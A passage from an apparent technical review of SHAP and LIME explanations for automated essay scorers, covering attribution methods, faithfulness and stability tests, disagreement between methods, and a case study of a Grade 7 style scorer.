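| None | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
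| Average | 3.9 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Every row uses the same scorer and essay, but the attribution for connectives ranges from 0 to 0.6. The bottom row gives the SHAP values using the whole reference set, with a base value of 3.9.

All of these rows are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with a model that multiplies two features, and conclude that different references answer different comparison questions. Explaining why an essay scored above the class average requires the class's essays as references, while explaining to a student why an essay missed the top score requires essays that received it. A SHAP value is therefore incomplete without a description of its reference essays.

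An essay can also lose points for a feature it lacks. Against the four-type reference set, an essay with none of the features gets −0.15 for connectives because half of the reference essays have them. This doesn't violate missingness, which applies to features missing from the input, not to features with a value of 0.

### Sharing credit between correlated features

In that reference set, every long essay has varied vocabulary and no short essay does. Real features are rarely so closely tied, but many are correlated, as word count and vocabulary measures often are. When features are correlated, two versions of SHAP can divide the same score quite differently.

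The interventional version, also called marginal, fills in absent features from the reference essays without regard to the features already known. If vocabulary is known to be varied, it still takes the length from all four types, including the short ones. The conditional version, also called observational, fills in only values that fit what is known. Since varied vocabulary occurs only in long essays here, knowing the vocabulary settles the length too, and the expected score jumps from 3.9 to 4.7. In the interventional version it rises only to 4.1. Averaged over all the orders, the attributions for the 5.0 essay are:

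| Version | L | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Both rows add up to 1.1, apart from rounding. The conditional version doubles the credit for vocabulary, which then equals the credit for length, even though the scorer's formula gives length a much larger weight.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then suggested the interventional calculation as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the right definition, because an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. Their example is a model that returns its first input and ignores the second. The inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1,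 the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional version gives each input 0.25, while the interventional version gives all 0.5 to the input the model uses.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict death within five years from the health records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model did use. In a second test, they used both versions of SHAP to rank the features behind a loan model's predictions, then reset hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional one.

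The argument for the conditional version is that the interventional one tests the scorer on inputs that don't occur. The invented reference set has no short essays with varied vocabulary, yet the interventional version requires scores for them. With real features, it might combine the word count of a 40-word answer with the sentence count of a 600-word essay. The training essays included no such inputs, so the scorer's output for them may be meaningless, and the attributions depend on that output.

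Conditional values can also be more useful when the goal is to learn about the world rather than about a model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tended to pick only some genes from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40. Because conditional values spread credit among correlated features, they can also help expose a scorer that relies on a sensitive characteristic through features that correlate with it.

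Conditional values are hard to calculate, though, because the software needs to know how the absent features behave for every possible set of known ones, and few reference essays match a given essay on even a handful of exact measurements. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, train an extra neural network to estimate these patterns. The explanation then depends on a second model that may be wrong. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies serious issues with both versions, because the conditional one needs this extra modelling and the interventional one uses unrealistic inputs. A third approach, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), accounts for how changing one feature would change others, but it requires knowing which features cause which, and this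 is seldom known.

For a teacher or test developer who wants to know what a scorer responds to, the interventional version seems the better choice, because the conditional version could make a scorer that never measured vocabulary appear to reward it. The interventional version still relies on unrealistic inputs, but removing near-duplicate features before training reduces this problem. Kumar and Boulanger cut their 1,592 features to 282 by removing features that barely varied and dropping one feature from every pair with a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7. However, the credit a remaining feature gets may then belong to a whole group of correlated features.

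### Four ways to calculate SHAP values

The invented scorer has 8 possible sets of features. CRASE5, ACT's scorer with 39 features, has about 550 billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. The main SHAP programs avoid evaluating every set by sampling or by using the structure of a particular type of model.

KernelSHAP works with any scorer, because it only requires running the scorer on altered inputs. It samples sets of features, scores each one, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the SHAP values, which makes it a close relative of LIME. A set with $s$ of the $M$ features present gets the weight

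$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

If there are 10 features, a set with one present has a weight of 0.1, and a set with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. Individual sets with very few or nearly all features present therefore count most. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the software forces the regression to match the scorer exactly on both.

KernelSHAP randomly samples sets of features, so two runs on the same essay can give different attributions. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several sampling methods on tree-based models. For models with 10 and 79 features, the method that approached the exact values fastest was a form of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set with the set of all the other features. With 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features whose contributions varied most did better. An essay scorer with hundreds of text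 features is closer to the 280-feature model.

TreeSHAP is for scorers built from decision trees, such as the boosted trees in CRASE5. Instead of sampling, it works through the branches and leaves of each tree and adds up the results. It has two forms. The interventional form uses reference essays and gives exact values. The path-dependent form approximates the conditional version without a reference set. When a branch depends on an absent feature, it follows both sides and weights them by the share of training essays that went each way. Each form gives the same values every time it is run. TreeSHAP is also much faster than sampling. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain one of their medical datasets, and more than three years for the interaction values.

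DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are designed for neural networks. DeepSHAP passes credit backward through the network, layer by layer, using simple solutions for each part. It is exact for a weighted sum but approximate for most networks, because it treats nonlinear parts of the calculation as linear.

GradientSHAP picks random points between a reference essay's feature values and those of the essay being explained. At each point, it measures how steeply the score changes with each feature and multiplies that slope by the difference between the two essays' values for the feature. It then averages the results across points. These averages can differ from the Shapley values. Suppose the invented scorer's features could take any value from 0 to 1 and its last term were $0.4L^2C$. With zeros as the reference, GradientSHAP would give two-thirds of that term to length and one-third to connectives, while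 the Shapley formula would split it evenly.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Cost per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any scorer, reference essays | Sampled estimate, usually interventional | Many runs of the scorer |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Tree-based scorer, reference essays | Exact values | Grows with the size of the trees and the number of references |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Tree-based scorer with training counts | Approximate conditional values | Grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth |
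| DeepSHAP | Access to the neural network, reference essays | Approximate interventional values | About one pass through the network per reference |
| GradientSHAP | A scorer with usable slopes, reference essays | Sampled approximation | One slope calculation per sampled point |

For boosted trees, there is little reason to use anything but TreeSHAP. For neural networks, the faster methods are attractive: on Kumar and Boulanger's essays, they took seconds while KernelSHAP took hours. An "exact" method calculates the chosen version of SHAP without error, but that version or the reference essays may still not suit the question.

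### Reading the plots

Researchers usually present SHAP values for many essays as plots. These are the interventional values for the four types of essay in the invented reference set, with a base value of 3.9:

| Features of the essay | Score | L | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, C and V | 5.0 | +0.65 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| L and V | 4.4 | +0.55 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| C only | 3.2 | −0.65 | +0.15 | −0.20 |
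| None | 3.0 | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

A summary plot has one row per feature and, in each row, one dot per essay. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its color shows whether the feature's value is high or low for that essay. If the dots in the length row lie to the right of zero for long essays and to the left for short ones, the scorer rewards length. If the colors are mixed on both sides, the feature's effect depends on other features or changes direction somewhere in its range.

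The rows are sorted from most to least important feature, measured by the average size of its SHAP values, ignoring sign. Length comes first with 0.60, and connectives and vocabulary tie at 0.20. This ranking can hide a feature that matters a lot in a few essays. A rare but serious error might rank low because its SHAP value is almost zero in most essays, and only a few dots far from zero would show its effect.

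A dependence plot shows a single feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis, its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and one dot per essay. For connectives, the dots at C = 1 would be at +0.15 for the short essays and +0.25 for the long ones. Such vertical spread among essays with the same feature value indicates that the feature interacts with another. Coloring the dots by length would show that the other feature here is length.

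Kumar and Boulanger use dependence plots to recommend whether a student should raise or lower a feature. The plots can suggest a direction, but the change in SHAP value they show is not the change in score. For a short essay, moving from C = 0 to C = 1 raises the SHAP value of connectives by 0.30 but the score by only 0.20. For a long essay, the same move raises the SHAP value by 0.50 and the score by 0.60. The difference comes from the attribution for length, which also changes even though the essay's length stays the same.

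## How LIME explains a score and how explanations are checked

Like SHAP, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the scorer on altered inputs. SHAP starts from a rule for sharing credit, while LIME fits a simple model to the scorer's behavior around one essay and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a year before SHAP appeared.

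### Fitting a simple model around one essay

LIME has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the essay, each with some of its words or features removed or changed at random.
2. Run the scorer on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to the copies' scores.

As a formula, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \Bigl[\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)\Bigr], \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

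Here $f$ is the scorer, $x$ is the essay, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that records which parts of the essay remain in the copy. The simple model $g$ comes from a family $G$ of readable models. The sum measures how far $g$'s output is from the scorer's, with more weight on copies closer to the essay. $D$ is the distance between the essay and the copy, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. $\Omega$ penalizes complicated explanations.

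For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limited each explanation to at most $K$ words. Their program picks the words with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits coefficients for those words alone. A word missing from the explanation may therefore still have affected the score.

Running the scorer takes most of the computing time. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while a large image network needed about 10 minutes. If the scorer is an LLM, explaining one essay with 5,000 copies would take 5,000 calls.

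Some scorers treat each possible score as a separate class and return a probability for each. LIME explains one class at a time, and its coefficients are easy to misread. Suppose an essay gets a 4, and would probably have got a 5 without its many uses of "however". The word has a positive coefficient for the class "4", although it lowered the score. LIME avoids this problem if it explains the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

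LIME can show that an accurate model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of the prediction for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

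### Changing features or deleting words

With a feature-based scorer, LIME can change the essay's feature values rather than its text. The software usually sorts each feature's values into ranges first, so a coefficient may apply to "more than 3 connectives per 100 words" rather than to connectives in general. The altered rows can contain combinations of values that no real essay has, as can also happen with interventional SHAP.

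With a scorer that reads text, LIME deletes words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard program does this. It picks a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, then deletes that many distinct words, removing every occurrence of each. The average copy loses about half of its vocabulary. One copy of the earlier text about Maria and the bus might read:

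> Maria the bus. The bus late, so read her. Stayed.

Students rarely write like this, and a scorer's training essays probably contained nothing similar, so its score for the copy may mean very little. The distance weights only partly solve the problem. In the standard program, a copy's weight depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words it has lost:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

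where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The copy above has lost 7 of 15 distinct words and still gets a weight of 0.56, compared with 1 for the intact text. Only copies that have lost nearly everything stop counting. At 90% the weight is 0.02.

Word deletion also limits what an explanation can show. If a scorer rewarded only length, every word would get a small positive coefficient, and a teacher looking at the highlighted words would not see that length drove the score. Lexical diversity has the same problem because it is a property of the whole text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a label that no single patch of the photograph can explain.

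Deleting whole sentences would do less damage. The remaining sentences would still be grammatical, although a pronoun may lose the noun it refers to, or a "however" may lose the statement it contrasts with. The explanation would then point to sentences, which a teacher can more easily compare with a rubric.

### How wide the neighborhood should be

The invented scorer, $3.0 + 1.0L + 0.2C + 0.4V + 0.4LC$, illustrates the effect of kernel width. The essay to explain is long ($L$), has frequent connectives ($C$) and varied vocabulary ($V$), and scores 5.0. Removing different combinations of these features gives only eight copies, including the unchanged essay, so LIME can use all of them. The table compares the scorer's output with two fits. The wide fit weights all eight copies equally, while the narrow fit puts nearly all the weight on the essay and the three copies that lack one feature.

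| Features kept | Score | Wide fit | Narrow fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, C and V | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| L and C | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| L and V | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| C and V | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| L | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| V | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| None | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The wide fit is $2.9 + 1.2L + 0.4C + 0.4V$. Its coefficients equal the SHAP values, but its total of 4.9 differs from the score of the essay it explains. A weighted sum has no term for the 0.4 points that length and connectives add in combination, so the fit spreads the error over all eight copies.

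The narrow fit, $2.6 + 1.4L + 0.6C + 0.4V$, matches the essay's score exactly. Unlike a SHAP value, each coefficient is exactly the number of points the essay would lose without that feature. However, the fit is 0.4 too low on the copies that have neither length nor connectives, because it subtracts the joint bonus twice.

Both fits describe the same scorer correctly within their own neighborhoods. But a user has to choose a width, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to do it. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. A teacher could have read that the word lowered or raised the output, depending on the width, which the explanation doesn't normally display.

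A narrow neighborhood is also hard to sample in a real essay. Suppose the 600-word essay on school hours has 250 distinct words. Of 5,000 random copies, only about 20 would lack exactly one word, so LIME would never test most words alone. With 30 sentences as the units instead, about 167 copies would lack exactly one sentence, or five or six for each sentence. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients stabilize as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and very steeply as the width shrinks. That number covers the worst case, and fewer copies may be enough in practice. Still, they describe the default of 5,000 as large for documents with a few dozen distinct words, and most essays have more.

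Their other results are more favorable. For simple decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the outcome. For a weighted sum of word frequencies, its coefficients are close to each word's true contribution. When two models are added together, LIME's explanation is approximately the sum of their separate explanations, which is useful for scorers that add up many small trees.

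### KernelSHAP as a version of LIME

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of weighted sum. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's objective produces Shapley values when it uses squared error, no complexity penalty, and the KernelSHAP weights given earlier. For the invented scorer, the fit has to match the full and empty copies exactly, and the other six copies get a weight of 1/3 each. The result is $3.0 + 1.2L + 0.4C + 0.4V$.

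LIME's usual settings don't guarantee that the parts add up to the score, as the wide fit's total of 4.9 shows. Its weights also keep falling as a copy loses more of the essay, while KernelSHAP's rise again for copies with almost nothing left, so KernelSHAP explains a single score using copies very unlike the essay. The 2016 paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* tested whether any reasonable weighting would give similar results, and found that LIME's standard weights divide nonlinear effects quite differently.

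The wide fit gives the same coefficients as SHAP only because no bonus in the invented scorer depends on all three features. If essays with all three features earned an extra 0.6 points, SHAP would add 0.2 to each attribution and the wide fit would add 0.15. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that, in general, different weightings lead to different recognizable coefficients, and one particular weighting leads to Shapley values.

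### Testing an explanation by deletion

A teacher's judgment that an explanation looks right is poor evidence that it is faithful to the model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation appears to a reader, from faithfulness to the model. *Enhancing Multi-Domain Automatic Short Answer Grading through an Explainable Neuro-Symbolic Pipeline* (2024) reports that Poulton and Eliens compared a model's important words with those chosen by human graders for short answers. This comparison is also a poor test of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a bad scoring model should disagree with good graders.

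Deletion tests compare the explanation with the scorer instead. If $r$ is the part of the essay that the explanation ranks highest, the usual measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the tester removes the top-ranked part, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only that part, and should be small. For the invented scorer, an explanation that ranks length first has a comprehensiveness of 1.4 and a sufficiency of 1.0. One that ranks connectives first does worse on both measures, with 0.6 and 1.8. *ferret* (2022), a toolkit that runs SHAP and LIME on transformers, repeats both tests with the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.

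Deleting almost anything from a text may change its score, so a drop in the score means little without a comparison. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting the sentences SHAP ranked highest with deleting random sentences of similar length. Its scorers rated the quality of teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts on a scale of 1 to 7. Deleting the ten top-ranked sentences lowered one scorer's rating by about 0.33 points on average, while deleting random sentences lowered it by about 0.08, so SHAP had evidently found sentences that this scorer used. The true influence of these sentences may be larger, because the averages include both positive and negative effects, which partly cancel.

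The same scorers had an average error of 0.96 to 1.00 points, about the same as the 0.96 from always predicting the median. A deletion test can therefore support an explanation of a nearly useless scorer, because it measures only whether the explanation fits the scorer, not whether the scorer fits the rubric.

Bueno and colleagues acknowledge that deletion disrupts the discourse, so part of any change in the score may be a reaction to broken text. Comparing the results with random deletion reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because important sentences may also be the ones that hold a text together. Deletion tests can also miss important content that is repeated. If an essay states its thesis twice, deleting either statement may leave the score unchanged even though the scorer depends on the thesis. Word-level LIME has an advantage in these tests because it learns from the same kind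 of damaged copies that they use. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) concludes that such tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness.

Another test avoids damaged inputs by removing the top-ranked features from the training data and retraining the model. If the new model is much worse, the features carried information. However, the new model is a different scorer and may have learned to rely on something else. Few schools could retrain a commercial scorer.

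### Checking the fit and the stability

LIME allows a check that SHAP's exact totals can't replace. Because it fits a surrogate (a more readable model that imitates the scorer), anyone can measure how well the imitation works on the altered copies:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-\bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the copies' scores. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score, and 0 means that it does no better than the average. The wide fit to the invented scorer has an $R^2$ of 0.98. If the explanation could use only one feature, it would be $3.3 + 1.2L$, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and a total of 4.5 for the essay that scored 5.0. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users such an estimate, and it would be sensible to make this standard, since a low value is a clear reason to discard an explanation.

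A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than a low one. The narrow fit has an $R^2$ of almost 1 on the heavily weighted copies, yet it is 0.4 points off for two of the others. On text, a high $R^2$ may also mean only that the surrogate predicts how the scorer treats broken sentences. Contributions that add up exactly to the score prove even less, because an explanation that credited all 2.0 points above the base to vocabulary would also add up to 5.0.

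Like KernelSHAP, LIME samples at random, so a second run may give a different answer. Suppose LIME drew only four copies of the invented essay. If it drew the intact essay and the three copies that each lack one feature, the coefficient for connectives would be 0.6. If it drew the empty copy and the three copies that each have only one feature, the coefficient would be 0.2. Larger samples reduce these differences, but a long essay has far more possible copies than any sample can cover.

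Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but later evidence is mixed. *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (2020) ran LIME three times on the same case, using a boosted-tree model that predicted loan defaults, and got stable results. However, the explanations became unstable when features were correlated, as essay features often are, even if there were few features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used both SHAP and LIME in a test for unequal treatment and found SHAP more stable.

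Stability can also mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Gunasekara and Saarela (2025), in *Explainable AI in Education*, tested this on predictions of whether students would pass a course. They made small random changes to a student's data, explained the prediction again, and measured the angle between the two sets of coefficients. The equivalent for an essay would be to correct one typo and see whether the explanation changes. Sometimes the explanation should change, because a small edit can send a tree-based scorer down a different branch and alter how it reaches the score.

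An explanation must be stable to be safe to act on, but stability doesn't make it correct. A program that attributed every score to length would pass any stability test. Fixing the random seed makes the software draw the same copies every time, so the runs are identical, but the coefficients are no more accurate.

### When SHAP and LIME disagree

Running both methods may not settle a user's doubts, because explanation methods can disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them said that the raw numbers weren't comparable, since LIME gives regression coefficients and SHAP gives shares of a prediction. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

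The researchers turned these habits into six measures of agreement. Suppose SHAP ranks length, spelling and connectives highest for an essay, and LIME ranks length, connectives and vocabulary highest. Two of the three features appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only length holds the same position on both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement counts shared features that push the score in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires the same position as well. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, one using rank correlation and the other comparing features in pairs.

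Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on slopes to several kinds of data. The results varied widely:

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| News sentences, top 11 words | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods |
| News sentences, all words | Rank correlation with other methods of 0.4–0.6 for LIME and 0.2–0.4 for KernelSHAP |
| Photographs divided into patches | Rank correlation of 0.90 and feature agreement of 0.95 between LIME and KernelSHAP |

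Explanations disagreed more as the number of features grew. This may be a problem for word-level explanations of essays, which are usually much longer than the news texts, where the average was only about 44 words. When practitioners saw conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or said they had no way to decide.

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, found a similar problem in education. Their models used weekly video and quiz activity to predict whether students would pass one of five online courses. The team used LIME, two forms of SHAP and two methods that search for changes to the input to explain predictions for 100 students per course. On one course, the five methods' lists of top-five features contained 13 different features, compared with 5 if the methods had fully agreed.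 Across all the courses, explanations by the same method resembled each other more than explanations of the same course did, so an instructor's decision about which behavior to encourage would have depended more on the method than on the course.

Krishna and colleagues found that LIME agreed most with the other methods on text and tables, while Swamy and colleagues found that it differed most from the others. Different settings are a likely reason. Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to LIME selecting only a few features, and Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the results to settle or far more than usual. Neither study therefore supports the general conclusion that LIME disagrees with SHAP. Both also used older neural networks, so their figures don't carry over directly to current scorers.

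For *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), researchers interviewed 26 university educators about conflicting LIME and SHAP explanations of such predictions, and the educators disagreed about which ones to trust. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more. That might make a scorer easier to explain, but the agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the explanations are right.

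Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their explanations are correct. Swamy and colleagues' two forms of SHAP agreed closely because they estimate the same quantity, and they would share any error caused by unrealistic inputs. Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, as the coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 for connectives in the invented scorer show. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers usually shouldn't ask which method is correct, because each rests on different assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as the reference inputs and how researchers altered the data.

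Fidelity tests don't produce a consistent winner either. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared LIME and SHAP on tables of housing and wine data, using a score on which random attributions get about 0. LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63 on the housing data, while LIME scored 0.31 and SHAP 0.29 on the wine data. The results depended much more on the data than on the method, so a good result for either method on one essay scorer is little reason to trust it on another.

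### How little of this work uses essays

Published tests comparing SHAP and LIME on essay scorers are hard to find, as are studies that apply LIME to essays. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, observe that people often assume explanations in automated essay scoring are reliable but rarely evaluate them. Bueno and colleagues' test used classroom transcripts and included SHAP but not LIME. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*, assess both methods for grading through legal and technical analysis.

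*EXPATS* (Manabe and Hagiwara, 2021), one of the closest examples, is an essay-scoring toolkit that uses a different method from LIME. It highlights words according to how steeply the score changes with each. In a low-scoring essay, it highlighted typos such as "ting", and in higher-scoring essays, rarer words such as "predators". Manabe and Hagiwara concluded from inspecting the highlights that the scorer was making reasonable decisions. Their inspection shows that the highlights were plausible but does not test their fidelity to the scorer.

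Researchers could compare SHAP and LIME on essays using existing methods. They could run both several times on the same scored essays, delete the sentences each ranks highest, and compare the changes in score with those from deleting random sentences of the same length. *Through the Sentence Lens* (2026) instead explains an essay's score with predictions for individual sentences, on the grounds that existing explanation methods are either counterintuitive or too complex for classrooms.

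## What SHAP found in a scorer of Grade 7 stories

In an early paper, Kumar and Boulanger trained a scorer on stories written by school students, explained its scores with SHAP, tested the fidelity of the explanations, and then revised a story to see how far its score would rise. The paper has 108 citations in the Scopus database.

### The stories and the scorer

The stories come from the ASAP benchmark. American seventh-graders wrote them about patience for a state test. The 1,567 stories with public scores average 171 words. Two human raters each gave every story 0 to 3 points for ideas, organization, style and conventions, and their ratings add up to a score from 0 to 6 for each trait. Kumar and Boulanger explained only the Style scores. The Style rubric covers effective word choice and varied sentences that suit the writer's purpose and audience.

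The raters gave the same style rating to 65.3% of the stories and were one point apart on nearly all the rest, for a QWK of 0.54. The scorer therefore learned from fairly noisy scores.

Kumar and Boulanger used 894 other stories from the same test to cut the number of features from 1,592 to 282, so the stories used for training and testing did not influence which features were kept. When two features were strongly correlated, they dropped the one that came later in the data file, so column order decided some of the feature names that appear in the explanations.

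The scorers were neural networks with two to six hidden layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The best two-layer network had about 9,000 weights and the best six-layer one about 22,000, far fewer than a transformer has. Kumar and Boulanger trained the networks on 80% of the stories and kept 314 for testing. For the explanations, they used ensembles, which average the outputs of five networks.

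The best runs matched the human score exactly on 51.9% to 55.1% of the 314 test stories. That isn't much better than always guessing 4, the most common score, which is right 46.3% of the time. The top run got about 28 more stories right than that guess would. The networks were much better than the constant guess at avoiding large errors. They came within one point on about 95% of the stories, compared with 79.7%, and their best QWK values were 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.

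These values can't be compared fairly with the raters' lower value of 0.54. The scorer's QWK uses a 0–6 scale and the raters' uses a 0–3 scale, and a longer scale tends to raise QWK slightly. The 0–6 score is also the sum of two ratings, which makes it less noisy than a single rating. Newer models have improved on these results only a little. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, reached a QWK of up to 0.73 on the same trait with fine-tuned language models.

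### What moved the Style scores

Kumar and Boulanger used GradientSHAP to explain the six-layer ensemble's scores for all 314 test stories. Word count raised the scores of long stories by up to 1.5 points and lowered those of short ones by up to 1.0. This 2.5-point range is more than twice the standard deviation of the human scores (1.10). The Style rubric doesn't mention length, although a longer story gives the writer more room to show varied sentences.

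Stories under 42 words also lost points because HD-D gives them a zero. The scorer had two versions of this feature, one for all words and one for function words such as "the" and "of", so a 30-word story could lose points for its word count and again for each zero. The correlation cut was supposed to remove such overlap. It probably failed here because HD-D depends strongly on length only around 42 words, which would hardly affect a correlation across all the stories.

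The total number of grammar errors affected scores sensibly. Only stories with no detected errors gained points, and two to four errors lowered a long story's score less than a short one's. But stories with many sentence fragments, one type of grammar error, gained points, and stories with none lost them.

Kumar and Boulanger consider this a fault in the scorer but don't establish its cause. One plausible explanation is that a longer story has more sentences that could be fragments. The software may also fail to detect fragments in the weakest writing. For either reason, a few detected fragments could be a sign of a better story. Some writers also use fragments on purpose, as in "Finally. My turn."

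Direct objects were another problem, because the fewer a story had per clause, the more this feature raised its score. Kumar and Boulanger expected the attribution to be highest somewhere in the middle of the range, since a rubric that asks for varied sentences should favor a mix of clauses with and without objects.

### How Essay 228 got a 3

Nobody can study 314 explanations closely, so Kumar and Boulanger picked a few stories using a method adapted from Ribeiro and colleagues' work on LIME. The method looks for a small set of stories whose explanations together involve as many of the important features as possible. If $I_j$ is the sum of the absolute SHAP values of feature $j$ over all the stories, then

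$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{covered}} \sqrt{I_j}}{\sum_{j} \sqrt{I_j}}.$$

A feature counts as covered if its absolute SHAP values in the chosen stories add up to more than a small threshold. The square root keeps a few very strong features from dominating the choice of stories. Four stories were enough to reach 93.9% coverage, and the scorer was off by two points on two of them.

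One of these was Essay 228, the weak story in which the software had failed to parse "my finger". It is a single broken sentence of about 17 words, ending "whe I broke my finger A week ago almost". The human score was 1, but the scorer gave it a 3.

Both HD-D zeros lowered the score, as they should for such a fragment of a story, but other features pushed it up:

- The scorer rewarded the apparent lack of a direct object.
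- A moving-average type-token ratio raised the score, presumably because so short a text hardly repeats a word. One diversity measure therefore treated the vocabulary as varied while another gave it zero.
- A measure of how many English words differ from each word by one letter also raised it, perhaps because the software treated fragments such as "whe" as words.
- A measure of logical connectives added points too, in a text with almost no logical structure.

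These features don't account for the whole error. The SHAP plot names only the 20 most important features. The other 262 together raised the score above the base value, by more than in any of the other three stories. A teacher who read only the named features would have missed the others' contribution to the score of 3.

The scorer made the opposite error on Essay 219, giving it a 2 when the human score was 4. It's less obvious that the scorer was wrong here, because the writer explains over and over that patience means waiting without complaining, and some teachers might prefer the 2.

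### Testing the explanations for fidelity

Faults like these are only worth pursuing if the SHAP values describe the scorer correctly. Kumar and Boulanger tested this by leaving out features and checking whether the scorer and the explanation reacted in the same way:

1. Choose 70 of the 282 features at random and set them to zero.
2. Run the scorer again and note whether the score changes by more than 0.10.
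3. Remove the SHAP values of the same 70 features from the explanation and note whether its total changes by more than 0.10.
4. Compare the two results.
5. Repeat this 500 times for every story.

Suppose a story's score falls from 4.0 to 3.7 when the 70 features are set to zero. If their SHAP values add up to +0.25, the explanation has correctly indicated a change. If they add up to only +0.05, it has missed one. A false alarm is the reverse case, in which the SHAP values add up to +0.25 but the score barely moves. The results are summarized as

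$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correctly indicated changes}}{\text{all indicated changes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correctly indicated changes}}{\text{all actual changes}}.$$

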